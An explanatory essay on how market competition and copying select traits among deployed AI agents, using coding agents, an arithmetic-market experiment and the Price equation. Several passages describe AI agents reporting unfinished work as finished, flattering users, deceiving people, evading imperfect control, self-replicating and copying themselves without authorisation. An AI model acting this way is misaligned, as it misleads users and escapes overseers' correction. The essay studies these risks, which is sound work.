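# Where competition selects among deployed AI agents, and which traits it spreads

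## What selection means in a population of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools and surrounding software that let it carry out a task in several steps. For example, when a developer describes a fault or a wanted feature, a coding agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. Dozens of coding agents compete for the same customers. OpenChamber's *AI coding agents in 2026* (2026), a buyer's guide from the maker of one of them, covers 36. Some gain users, some lose them and some vanish, while developers copy the successful ones and change the copies. Over time, the mix of features on offer shifts. The shift is selection, in the biologist's sense, when it happens because agents with a certain feature gained more users or were copied more often than agents without it.

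Roo Code was an agent that ran inside the code editor VS Code. According to VibecodeHQ's *Roo Code Is Shutting Down* (2026), it began as a fork of an older agent called Cline, meaning a copy of Cline's source code that a new team then developed separately. In 2025 another team forked Roo Code to make Kilo. In April 2026, Roo Code (2026) announced that it would close the product on May 15. The extension had passed 3 million downloads, but its makers no longer believed that code editors were the future of coding. They sent their users to Cline, which they said had incorporated much of what they had built. Kilo (2026) offered the same users a migration guide and told them that Roo Code had recommended no successor, which the closing notice contradicts. Amplifying's *Kilo Code*, an entry in an index of coding agents, lists Kilo as active in October 2026, three months after the company Anaconda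 bought it.

A deployed agent is an AI system in real use, meaning the model and everything built around it. A population is a set of deployed agents that someone chooses among, such as the coding agents a developer might install in an editor. A trait is a measurable feature of an agent, such as its accuracy, cost per task, or tendency to deceive. A lineage is an agent and its modified descendants, such as Cline, its descendant Roo Code, and Roo Code's descendant Kilo.

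Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent gains or loses copies or use, relative to the others present, so an agent can add users every month and still lose share. Copies and use can diverge. Kilo's guide described Roo Code's 3 million downloads as "three million developers", although one developer may install an extension on several machines and never open it again. Surveys come closer to measuring use. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by the software company JetBrains, found that Anthropic's Claude Code was the most used agent, at 39%, but only 31% called it their primary tool. OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% in January to 16% by the middle of the year.

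### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether a population can evolve by selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation). Parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for a cultural one, so the principles could also apply to software.

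Coding agents meet all three conditions for selection. They vary, since some work in a terminal and others in an editor. Even close relatives differ. Roo Code granted its agent permissions by group of tools, while Kilo now applies a rule of "allow", "ask" or "deny" to each action. Coding agents also inherit traits. Kilo shares a revision history with Roo Code and kept its custom modes, project rules and way of editing and running code, though it dropped a few features and added others, such as subagents that work in parallel. Finally, coding agents spread at different rates. Codex grew fivefold in the months when Roo Code closed.

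Software inheritance is looser than biological inheritance. In April 2026 Kilo's team put on general release an extension rebuilt on the engine of a different agent, OpenCode, so Kilo now has code from one ancestor and many of its features from another. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to AI agents and argues that the outcome would be dangerous, though some disagree. He holds that heredity requires only similarity between successive versions, so imitating a rival's behaviour or reusing its training data would count. That reading is sensible, because Cline's adoption of Roo Code's ideas spread those ideas whether or not anybody copied code.

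Lewontin restated his principles in 1978, and the later wording suits a forecaster better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that the earlier version requires offspring to inherit fitness from their parents, while the later one requires them to inherit traits. Even the later conditions can hold without a trait becoming more common. Suppose that developers make many loose imitations of a popular agent, all of which lose its habit of asking before it deletes a file, and a few faithful copies of an obscure agent with the same habit. Agents with the habit leave many descendants, and some of those descendants inherit it, but the habit does not spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha therefore replaces two of the conditions with the single requirement that the agents that leave more descendants be the ones whose descendants show more of the trait.

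A difference in success also doesn't show what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that variants could reproduce at different rates even if the variation had nothing to do with the result. Roo Code's makers said they closed it because it ran in an editor. Kilo's *The AI Coding Shakeout Is Here* rejects that explanation, and Kilo, which also runs in an editor, found a buyer. One closure cannot show that selection is working against editor-based agents, but a higher closure rate among them than among terminal agents would be initial evidence.

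### Selection, learning, design and drift

A population can change in several ways that look alike from outside. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that helps distinguish them. Each population had 20 agents running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but each token (a small chunk of text used to measure a model's output) cost one unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the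 five most profitable survivors.

Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors cost money. When text cost money, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

The agents in both markets had no memory, received no feedback and never saw the payment rule, so none of them learned anything. The averages moved only because some prompts left the population and others entered it. Learning is change within one agent. Pilgrim and colleagues point to a bidding arena built by Ying and colleagues, where agents reflect on their results and rewrite their own instructions, and where deceptive bidding emerged. Learning of this kind can spread a trait to every agent without anyone dropping or copying one. Selection can't change a trait while the list of agents stays fixed, so any change then comes from learning or from somebody updating the agents.

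Updating an agent is an act of design. When Kilo's engineers replaced Roo Code's tool groups with permission rules, they made a decision for everyone who installed the new version, and the change didn't depend on any rival losing customers. Selection follows when users, buyers and copiers determine how common a trait becomes after an engineer has put it into an agent. The two are harder to separate when engineers add a feature because it is winning elsewhere, which is both a design decision and an act of copying. The experiment also combines them. Nobody told the rewriting model what sort of prompt to aim for, whereas engineers who run prompt-optimising software give it a set goal. But the researchers did write the rule that only the top five could leave copies, which is tidier than copying in real markets, and they concede that the set-up resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic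 measure of success.

Drift is change through chance alone. Biologists and philosophers often describe selection as sampling that discriminates between types and drift as sampling that does not. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version of their population without any money, removing two agents at random each round and replacing them with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts. Twenty founding lineages went in. After 25 rounds an average of 6.7 remained, and the largest held 32% of the population. An observer who saw only the final round might well have taken that lineage for a winner and gone looking for the secret of its success, when there was none. (In the market that charged for text the leading lineage held 93%, which is much harder to put down to luck.)

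Mutation bias, which is change that the copying process introduces regardless of what succeeds in the market, can also be mistaken for selection. In the same version, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even though nothing rewarded it. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance, but the model that reworded the prompts may have tended to make them more elaborate. That tendency may also explain some of the rise to 94% in the paying market.

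### Three margins

How strongly selection acts, and on which traits, depends on the margin, which is where an agent gains or loses its next user. Later sections distinguish three margins: a new niche, a saturated role and a resource frontier.

A new niche is a task or a group of users that no existing agent serves well. An agent that enters one is like the first bakery in a village where people have been driving to the next town for bread. The bakery has no local rival, so people may buy even mediocre bread there to avoid the drive.

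In a saturated role, several close substitutes already serve the task, and one agent's gain is mostly another's loss. Two petrol stations at the same crossroads compete this way. A driver who fills up at one will not fill up at the other, and a small difference in price can move many customers.

At a resource frontier, compute, money, data or customers are growing faster than the agents can use them up. Similarly, when a town adds houses faster than its plumbers can take on work, the firm that trains apprentices fastest ends up with most of the town's customers, even though no plumber takes a customer from another.

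That last case fits Lewontin's argument that selection does not need scarcity, contrary to a common intuition. He wrote that two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can consume are still under selection if they divide at different speeds. If the strains start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then after three hours the faster strain has doubled nine times and the slower six. The faster strain now makes up 89% of the total, although neither has deprived the other of food.

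One product's history can involve competition at more than one margin. When Roo Code closed, Cline and Kilo competed for its users in a saturated role, since both are open-source extensions for the same editor. Roo Code's makers, hoping for a newer niche, moved to Roomote, a cloud agent that people use through Slack.

### Traits that spread and traits that persist

A trait spreads when it becomes more common because selection favours it, and persists when it stays common without being favoured. For example, Kilo inherited custom modes, which let a developer define specialised versions of an agent, from Roo Code. If users choose agents partly for their custom modes, and agents without them lose users, the trait is spreading. If Kilo's team kept the modes because they came with the code and nobody minded, the trait is merely persisting. The two cases look the same in a list of features but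 differ when someone removes the trait. If selection favours it, the agent loses users and the trait tends to return; otherwise, it can disappear without anyone noticing.

A trait's share can stay constant even when selection is acting. If each of two types does better when it is the rarer one, selection returns the mix to a balance after every disturbance. A trait's share can also rise without selection favouring that trait directly. In the market that charged for text, wrong answers became the norm although the payment rule did not reward them. They spread because the market favoured short answers, and a model that writes out less of its working makes more mistakes. In biologists' terms, accuracy and length are correlated traits here, so selection on one also changes the other.

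Knowing that competition among AI agents is fierce, as many forecasts say, is not enough to predict which traits it will spread. There is little doubt that market forces will drive which agents people build and deploy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) takes this as given and treats how they will do so as an open question. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the two markets were about equally harsh at the outset. By their payment rules, the average starting agent lost roughly 215 units a round where errors cost money and 209 where text did, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds in either market. Yet one market ended with agents that were nearly always right and the other with agents that were nearly always wrong, and no one could have predicted which would be which from the number of early bankruptcies alone.

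Competition also cannot change how common a trait is when every competing agent has it, because the trait's share stays at 100% whichever agent wins. Coding agents have been moving toward that state on some features. Van der Lee (2026) notes in *Cursor vs Claude Code vs Codex* that these three products used to differ in where the developer works (terminal or editor) and where the agent runs (the developer's own machine or the cloud). Now they overlap on both, so a developer who switches between them for some other reason no longer changes how common any of these options is.

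The shared trait may come from the underlying model rather than from the programs' features. Many coding agents are programs that call another company's model, which is why OpenChamber advises buyers to judge the program and the model separately. If every program in a population calls the same model, competition among the programs can change the instructions and tools they give it, but not the model's own habits. In the experiment, every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across individual agents, the correlation between answer length and accuracy was about 0.8 in both markets and in the population without money. Over twenty-five rounds of bankruptcy, answers became much longer and more accurate in one market and much shorter and less accurate in the other. The correlation itself came from the model, so selection could have acted on it only if the population had included a second model.

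## Establish what is copied and who decides

A forecaster needs to know what is copied, because competition can change only that, and who or what chooses the survivors, because that also affects the outcome. In the arithmetic experiment, the system prompt was copied and a rule about profit determined which agents survived.

An agent can pass on its weights, its system prompt, its surrounding software or its product line. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to produce its answers. The surrounding software includes the agent's tools and permissions. A product line is the series of versions that a company sells under one name, with the features by which customers and rivals know it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds stored memories and adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for one purpose. The unit that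 is copied could even be larger than a product. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Society, 2026) describes the biologist Paul Rainey's view that people and AI could form a single evolving unit if their combinations varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation. A consultancy that opened branches with the same mix of staff and agents would partly meet these conditions.

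An agent's software, prompts and model weights can be copied separately. When Kilo's team forked Roo Code, it copied the surrounding software and the prompts inside it, but no weights, because the models belonged to other companies. Anyone who predicts that Roo Code's descendants will be more honest than Roo Code needs to specify whether the honesty comes from the prompts or the model.

A developer, a user, the agent itself or routing software can make the decision. Routing software sends each request to one of several models or agents, using a rule based on price, speed or expected quality. Users and routers often increase an agent's use without copying anything, but use also counts towards fitness. The times and fidelities in the table are judgements based on how each kind of copying works, not measurements.

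| What passes on | Developer decides | User decides | Routing software decides | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains a successor with the old data and methods: months, loose | Downloads an open model: hours, exact. Retrains it: days, close | Starts more copies of the model that fits its rule: seconds to minutes, exact | Copies its weights to another machine: minutes to hours, exact |
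| System prompt | Reuses and edits a prompt: minutes, exact outside the edits | Pastes in a prompt that somebody shared: minutes, exact | Sends more tasks to one stored prompt: seconds, exact | Rewrites its own instructions after a task: minutes, loose |
| Surrounding software | Forks a code base: minutes, exact at first | Installs an extension: minutes, exact | Sends more tasks to one program: seconds, exact | Writes a new version of its own tools: minutes to hours, partial |
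| Product line | Imitates a rival's features: weeks to months, loose | Renews or switches a subscription: monthly, exact until the next update | Moves requests to another supplier: seconds, exact until the next update | Calls one product rather than another: seconds, exact until the next update |

The less accurately a trait is copied, the larger the advantage it needs to spread. Suppose that one copy in ten loses a trait and that agents without it never acquire it. While the trait is rare, it spreads only if agents that have it are copied over 11% more often than the others, because only 90% of their copies keep the trait and 1.11 × 0.9 is about 1. With exact copying, any advantage is enough. A slight tendency to flatter could therefore spread through downloaded weights but fail to spread through rivals' imitations.

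Exact copying, however, produces no new variation for selection to act on. Most computer viruses multiply without changing, which is why the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), count them as a marginal case of natural selection. Much new variation in living things starts as copying errors, but in AI agents it comes mostly from people and models that edit, retrain and imitate, so the changes can be large and planned. An agent can also inherit what its ancestor learned, as HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out, while most animals cannot. Traits can pass between existing agents too, as some of Roo Code's features did to Cline. A forecaster who counted only brands would have recorded those features as having lost, even though they survived in Cline.

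### The same agents under different deciders

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Companies adopt the agents that perform best, since rivals would otherwise overtake them. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less constrained agent does better whenever breaking the law undetected would bring an advantage. An agent that daily operations depend on is hard to switch off, so it stays in use longer than one that a company can easily remove. As months pass without a visible mistake, companies cut back their checks, and eventually AI systems design their own successors. Altruism does evolve in nature, for instance through help among relatives or the exchange of favours, but Hendrycks expects such mechanisms to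 do little for people once AI surpasses them.

In Hendrycks's argument, companies choose the agents at first, but by the end the agents are producing their own successors. Hendrycks shows that AI agents could meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich object that these conditions hold in dog breeding as well as in the wild, and that selfishness is to be expected only in the wild, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about the theory but argue that the difference is decisive for predicting traits.

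Boudry and Friederich build on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population is rated on several scales, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves, how smoothly small changes alter their success, and how far success depends on their own features rather than on accident. Bacteria in a flask would be near the Darwinian extreme. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how far an intelligent agent directs the process, either by designing the variants or by choosing among them, and they think the choosing matters more. Even if variants arise at random, a breeder who picks the gentlest animal in each litter will end up with gentle animals.

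Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, yet the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control. By their standard AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They add that domesticated does not mean safe, since an army could breed agents for lethality just as people have bred dogs to fight.

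Biologists disagree about whether control of reproduction is what makes a species domestic. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species have emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic from non-domestic populations. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that house cats, most of which choose their own mates, are also a difficult case for their criterion. A forecaster can avoid this dispute by asking who chooses and by what criterion.

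Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, criticizes Hendrycks for offering no model, although biology and economics have many to draw on. Even a crude model shows how much the outcome depends on who decides whether to keep an agent. Suppose an agent that reports unfinished work as finished wins 2% more customers a month than an honest one, because its results look better, and each customer has a 0.1% chance a month of catching it. If customers decide separately, and leave only when they catch the agent themselves, the dishonest agent still gains about 1.9% a month on the honest one, and the habit spreads. If the developer decides instead, and withdraws the agent at the first complaint, then with 1,000 customers the chance of at least one complaint is 63% in the first month and 95% within three. The habit will probably be gone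 within three months, even though the agent and the customers are the same in both cases.

### What a breeder can see

The developer in that example acts on complaints, which arise only after somebody notices the fault. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised a related worry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. This is nearly the same division as domesticated and feral, but the three researchers think Boudry and Friederich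 are too confident about the breeder's side.

Animal breeders selected for traits such as fur and milk, which had no bearing on whether people could control the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says the team thinks selecting for cognitive capacity will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. More capable systems would then also tend to be harder to control.

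In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry points to chess programs, which decades of selection have made far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. The example shows that greater capability doesn't inevitably make a program harder to control. But a chess program can only propose moves, whereas an agent that runs commands and spends money can use extra ability against its operators. Researchers could test whether capability and resistance to control are correlated among deployed agents by checking whether more capable versions break more of their operators' restrictions.

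Boudry condensed his essay into a PNAS comment arguing that the original paper had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding under human control can go wrong. They argued that people can judge a complex AI system only by its phenotype (its outward behaviour), which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry conceded that this was probably true, but pointed out that breeders had worked the same way for millennia, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genetics.

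The history of breeding is less comforting than Boudry suggests. He and Friederich mention in their paper that breeders who didn't understand heredity sometimes made potatoes poisonous. People soon notice when a potato they eat is poisonous, but a rare failure in an agent can stay hidden much longer. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it. An agent that handles a million tasks a day will do it about ten times a day. Exact copying makes the problem worse because every copy has the same fault, whereas puppies in a litter differ.

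The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry replies that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anybody, because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives. That is true of a single running copy, which ends with its task, but not of a system prompt or a product line. If customers renew a subscription because an agent's misleading reports please them, those reports help keep the product line in use, even if no copy wants anything. The two sides would disagree less if they specified which unit they mean.

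Boudry and Friederich have a better argument against the idea that breeding would produce a secretly selfish agent. An agent that hides its selfishness to pass selection must already be selfish, so the idea presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. If the selfishness built up gradually, developers would have to miss it, or fail to correct it, generation after generation. But selection can favour misleading behaviour even in agents that are not selfish to begin with. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that help an agent spread, and notes that rewarding a system for what human judges believe to be true can teach it to tell them what they expect to hear.

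Control over which agents are copied protects people from traits that the controllers can detect and want to remove. A fault that never shows up in tests can persist despite this control, and a fault that improves test results will spread because of it.

### Whether a market is a breeder

Customers and rivals make many of the decisions about today's agents, so the domestication argument works only if a market behaves enough like a breeder. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has an aim, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and change the breed without planning to. A market looks more like unconscious selection, because a customer may think carefully about one purchase, but nobody plans how millions of purchases will change the population. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results no one intended.

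Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the trade in openly available models resembles ecology more than domestication. Copying and modifying such models is cheap, and even if the original developer selects for docility, platforms further down the chain may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that domestication seldom had a central plan either. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners wanted different things and bred their animals in many directions. Similar differences among buyers of AI agents should make it less likely that all agents converge on one domineering type. This is a good argument about traits on which buyers differ, but it is weaker for traits they agree on, and nearly every buyer wants an agent that is cheap and seems to succeed.

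Still, buyers' wishes narrow the range of traits that can win. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) compares choosing a product with choosing a mate. A woman's preference for unfaithful men can survive even though it harms her, because her sons may also be unfaithful and give her many grandchildren. A customer's bad choice of product has no such reproductive benefit, and a customer who dislikes an agent can stop paying for it. Selection by consumers should therefore favour both usefulness and flattery, since both please the buyer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly concludes that a drive to dominate comes from competing for resources under natural selection, whereas people select AI for being useful.

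The comparison with mates is right about harm that customers notice and can escape. It's weaker when a product is both pleasant and harmful. Boudry himself mentions that tobacco companies designed cigarettes for maximum appeal and addictiveness, and smokers kept buying them. He fairly attributes the damage to the companies' pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution, but under either explanation a forecaster would expect the harmful trait to spread.

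Markets find it harder to select against agents that harm people other than the buyer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition coincided with greater safety. Airlines published their safety records and investigated accidents, and governments regulated them. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But passengers were choosing planes they would sit in themselves. A company whose sales agent pesters or misleads strangers may lose nothing by it, and those strangers have no say in which agent the company buys.

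Buyers may also leave the work of selecting good agents to one another. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) analyses a case in which AI stays aligned with people because they direct their support to the AI that benefits them. Directing support takes effort, and when everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favours people who avoid that effort. Checking an agent's work often creates the same problem, because a customer who audits a widely used agent and reports its faults also helps all the customers who did not. A market can therefore select agents as a breeder with foresight would when the buyer notices the harm, suffers it and can switch. Where the harm falls on others, the market needs liability, regulation or some other arrangement that makes the buyer bear the consequences.

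According to Marginal Revolution, military buyers are likely to value obedience to an extreme degree. Selection would then favour obedient agents, and the risk would come from the people giving the orders. This would be a very successful example of domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

Ramsey and Tao (2026) hold that selfishness is not the source of the danger. That view fits the obedient weapon, the agent that flatters its user, and the agent that answers arithmetic problems wrongly because short answers are cheaper. Even manipulation needs neither intelligence nor an intention to dominate. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts, and adds that an efficient self-replicating system could harm people just by diverting resources they need. These examples don't refute Hendrycks, because his definition of selfishness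 covers behaviour without intent. But "selfish" is a poor label for a trait in a forecast, because it groups together behaviours that different buyers would reward or punish. An evaluator can instead count how often an agent reports unfinished work as finished, then ask who would notice.

### When agents decide

All parties to the dispute agree that agents that copied themselves outside a controlled environment, without human supervision, would be dangerous. Researchers have observed self-copying in Tierra, a sealed simulated world where small programs compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception emerged there without anyone choosing which programs survived.

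It can be hard to tell how close a real system is to that state. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is edging towards the ecosystem scenario. This system takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version of its code, and tests the result. The agents improve their own ability to write code, but Boudry notes that success on two sets of programming tasks that people chose largely determines which agents produce offspring. The agents' code is copied, and researchers set the tests used to select it, so by that reckoning this is a breeder scenario in which the breeding is automated.

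Boudry and Friederich think that if agents took over the deciding as well, they would probably plan their own evolution, and that their foresight would make this selection no blinder than selection by people. But if some AI systems design more successors than others, and successors resemble their designers, the traits of the prolific designers will become more common, however carefully each of them plans. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this case. It replaces the random steps of biological mutation with a directed walk through a branching tree of possible programs, and future traits depend partly on how well earlier systems designed and propagated their descendants. AI systems would also plan for their own goals, and their criteria for a good successor may differ from the ones people would use.

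People would try to stop such agents, but imperfect control would select for the agents best able to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For this reason, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over replication to be complete. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects a long arms race between defenders and any agents that escaped, as with computer viruses, rather than a final victory. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since most computer viruses can't redesign themselves.

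Some of the necessary abilities already exist. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They add that this is not yet a result of evolution. In the agent break-outs of 2026, agents got past their restrictions, but public accounts do not describe lineages in which copies inherited changes that affected how fast they spread.

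Rana and Singh suggest that an assessor could recognise the change by checking whether a system can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in those instances, whether anything modifies them, whether rewards or survival favour some variants, and whether the system has access to resources such as browsers and cloud computers. An agent that copies itself perfectly but loses its memory after every task would meet only some of these criteria. It could become very numerous, but its copies would not inherit anything it learned during a task.

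## Measure selection and separate it from chance

Counting the agents with a trait before and after a round of copying shows whether the trait has become more common, but not why. In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any such change into two parts, one due to unequal success and one due to imperfect copying. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone, without assuming anything about genes, so it holds for software as well as for animals.

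### The Price equation

Let z be the amount of a trait an agent has, and w the number of its copies in the next count, including the original if it is still in use. For a feature that an agent either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and the average of z is the share of agents with the feature. Let Δz be the average z of an agent's copies minus the agent's own z. A bar over a letter, or an E in front of a bracket, means the average over the starting population.

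Each agent contributes w copies to the next count, and each copy has, on average, z + Δz of the trait. Adding up the trait over all the copies and dividing by their number gives the new average:

new average = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The old average, z̄, equals w̄z̄/w̄. Subtracting it leaves the change:

change in z̄ = (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The expression E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The Price equation is therefore:

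change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance term is the selection term, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The rest is the transmission term, which measures how copying changes the trait, including through mutation bias.

In a population of 100 agents, 60 lack a trait and 40 have it. At the next count, there are still 60 without the trait, but the number with it has grown by half, to 60. The trait's share has risen from 0.40 to 0.50. The equation gives the same increase. The average agent left 1.2 copies (w̄), E(wz) is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60, and w̄z̄ is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. The covariance is the difference, 0.12, and dividing it by 1.2 gives 0.10.

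Suppose that a tenth of the copies lose the trait. Six of the 60 no longer have it, leaving 54 out of 120, a share of 0.45. The selection term is still +0.10, and the transmission term is −0.05. If these rates continued, the share would level off at 0.70, where the loss in copying cancels the gain from selection. Someone who measured the share only then would find it constant and might conclude that buyers were indifferent to the trait, although agents with it were still outgrowing the others by half.

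Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true of any two counts, and not a prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. A forecaster learns from the equation to estimate how strongly the trait is associated with success and how copying changes the trait. Last year's estimates predict next year's change only if both quantities stay roughly the same.

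### Success by luck

The covariance includes all success, even success due to luck. Gardner corrects for this by using the expected number of copies of an agent instead of the actual number. Nobody can observe the expected number, so in practice a forecaster estimates how large a change luck alone would produce.

In the worked example, if each of the 120 new agents had copied a parent picked at random, the trait's share would typically have ended up four or five points above or below 40%, and a change of ten points would have happened about once in thirty rounds. The rise to 50% is suggestive but not conclusive. Among 10,000 agents, the typical swing would be less than half a point, and the same rise would be overwhelming evidence against chance. However, the sample size should be the number of separate decisions rather than the number of agents, because a company that installs 5,000 copies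 of one agent in an afternoon has made only one choice.

Luck can also push a population in a particular direction. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, showed that when fitness is uncertain, populations tend to move towards types whose success varies less. Suppose two types of agent have equal shares. One keeps its numbers every month. The other depends on a single supplier's model and is equally likely to grow or shrink by half, so its expected growth is also zero. After a month the steady type has either 40% or 67% of the population, an average of 53%. Rice doesn't count this average gain as selection, because both types have the same expected growth.

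### How fast selection can act

The geneticist James Crow proposed the "opportunity for selection" as a measure of how much selection is possible in a population, whatever the trait. It is the variance of fitness divided by the square of mean fitness, Var(w)/w̄². If every agent leaves the same number of copies, the measure is zero and selection cannot change any trait.

The measure caps the speed of change because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The selection term is therefore at most the trait's standard deviation times the square root of the opportunity for selection. *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* derives the same ceiling for populations that change continuously. In the worked example, the variance of fitness is 0.06 and the square of average fitness is 1.44, so the opportunity is about 0.042 and its square root is 0.204.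 Multiplying this by the trait's standard deviation of 0.49 gives 0.10, which matches the rise that occurred because the trait accounted for all the differences in success. The same formula limits any other trait in that population. If half the agents had a chatty tone, selection could have changed that share by at most about ten percentage points in that round.

A forecaster who knows only how much agents' growth rates vary can therefore reject some predictions as too fast. This speed limit applies only to selection, and a vendor's update can still change every copy of an agent overnight.

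The opportunity for selection becomes very large when most of a population fails. Shuster, Pyzyna and colleagues (2018), in *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides*, used simulated rats to compare poisons and sterilising treatments with contraceptives that lower fertility without eliminating it. The poisons and sterilising treatments created far more opportunity for resistance to evolve, because the few unaffected rats produced the whole next generation. The same calculation applies to agents. If one agent in ten survives and the survivors do equally well, the opportunity is 9, and selection could move the average of a trait by up to three standard deviations. If instead every agent loses nine tenths of its use, the opportunity is zero. Much of the change in a population may therefore happen in the few months when many agents fail, and yearly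 averages would not show when it happened.

A large opportunity for selection can also come from luck. The version of the arithmetic experiment without money removed and copied agents at random, so nothing was under selection. Its rules still gave an opportunity of about 0.2 a round, nearly five times that of the worked example. Van Daalen and Caswell (2017), in *Lifetime reproductive output*, call this an apparent opportunity and advise calculating what luck would produce before looking for other explanations. *Disentangling the causes of temporal variation in the opportunity for sexual selection* compared field studies of animals with simulations of random mating and often found no difference. In male squirrel monkeys, however, the measured opportunity was above the simulated range from the third day, and the largest male accounted for 70% of the observed copulations.

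### Traits that move together

In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure selection on correlated traits in wild populations. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) describes their two examples, house sparrows and plant-feeding bugs caught in storms. Lande and Arnold compared the dead with the survivors using multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each body measurement on survival while holding the others constant. This estimate is the trait's selection gradient, written β. Among the bugs, the gradient was −0.74 for wing length and +0.58 for thorax size. Bugs with long wings tend to have a large thorax too, so a study of wing length alone would have mixed the harm from long wings with the benefit of a large thorax.

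For two traits measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of r between them, selection shifts the average of trait 1 by:

shift in trait 1 = β₁ + rβ₂

The term β₁ is direct selection on trait 1, and rβ₂ is the shift in trait 1 caused by selection on trait 2. If copies inherit both traits and the link between them, trait 1 changes in the next generation even when β₁ is zero, which is called a correlated response.

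Only the inherited part of a shift lasts. Breeders write this part as R = h²S, where S is the shift among the selected parents and h² is the heritable fraction of the variation. If half of the variation in accuracy among agents comes from how easy their tasks happened to be, only half of a shift in accuracy will remain after the agents are copied.

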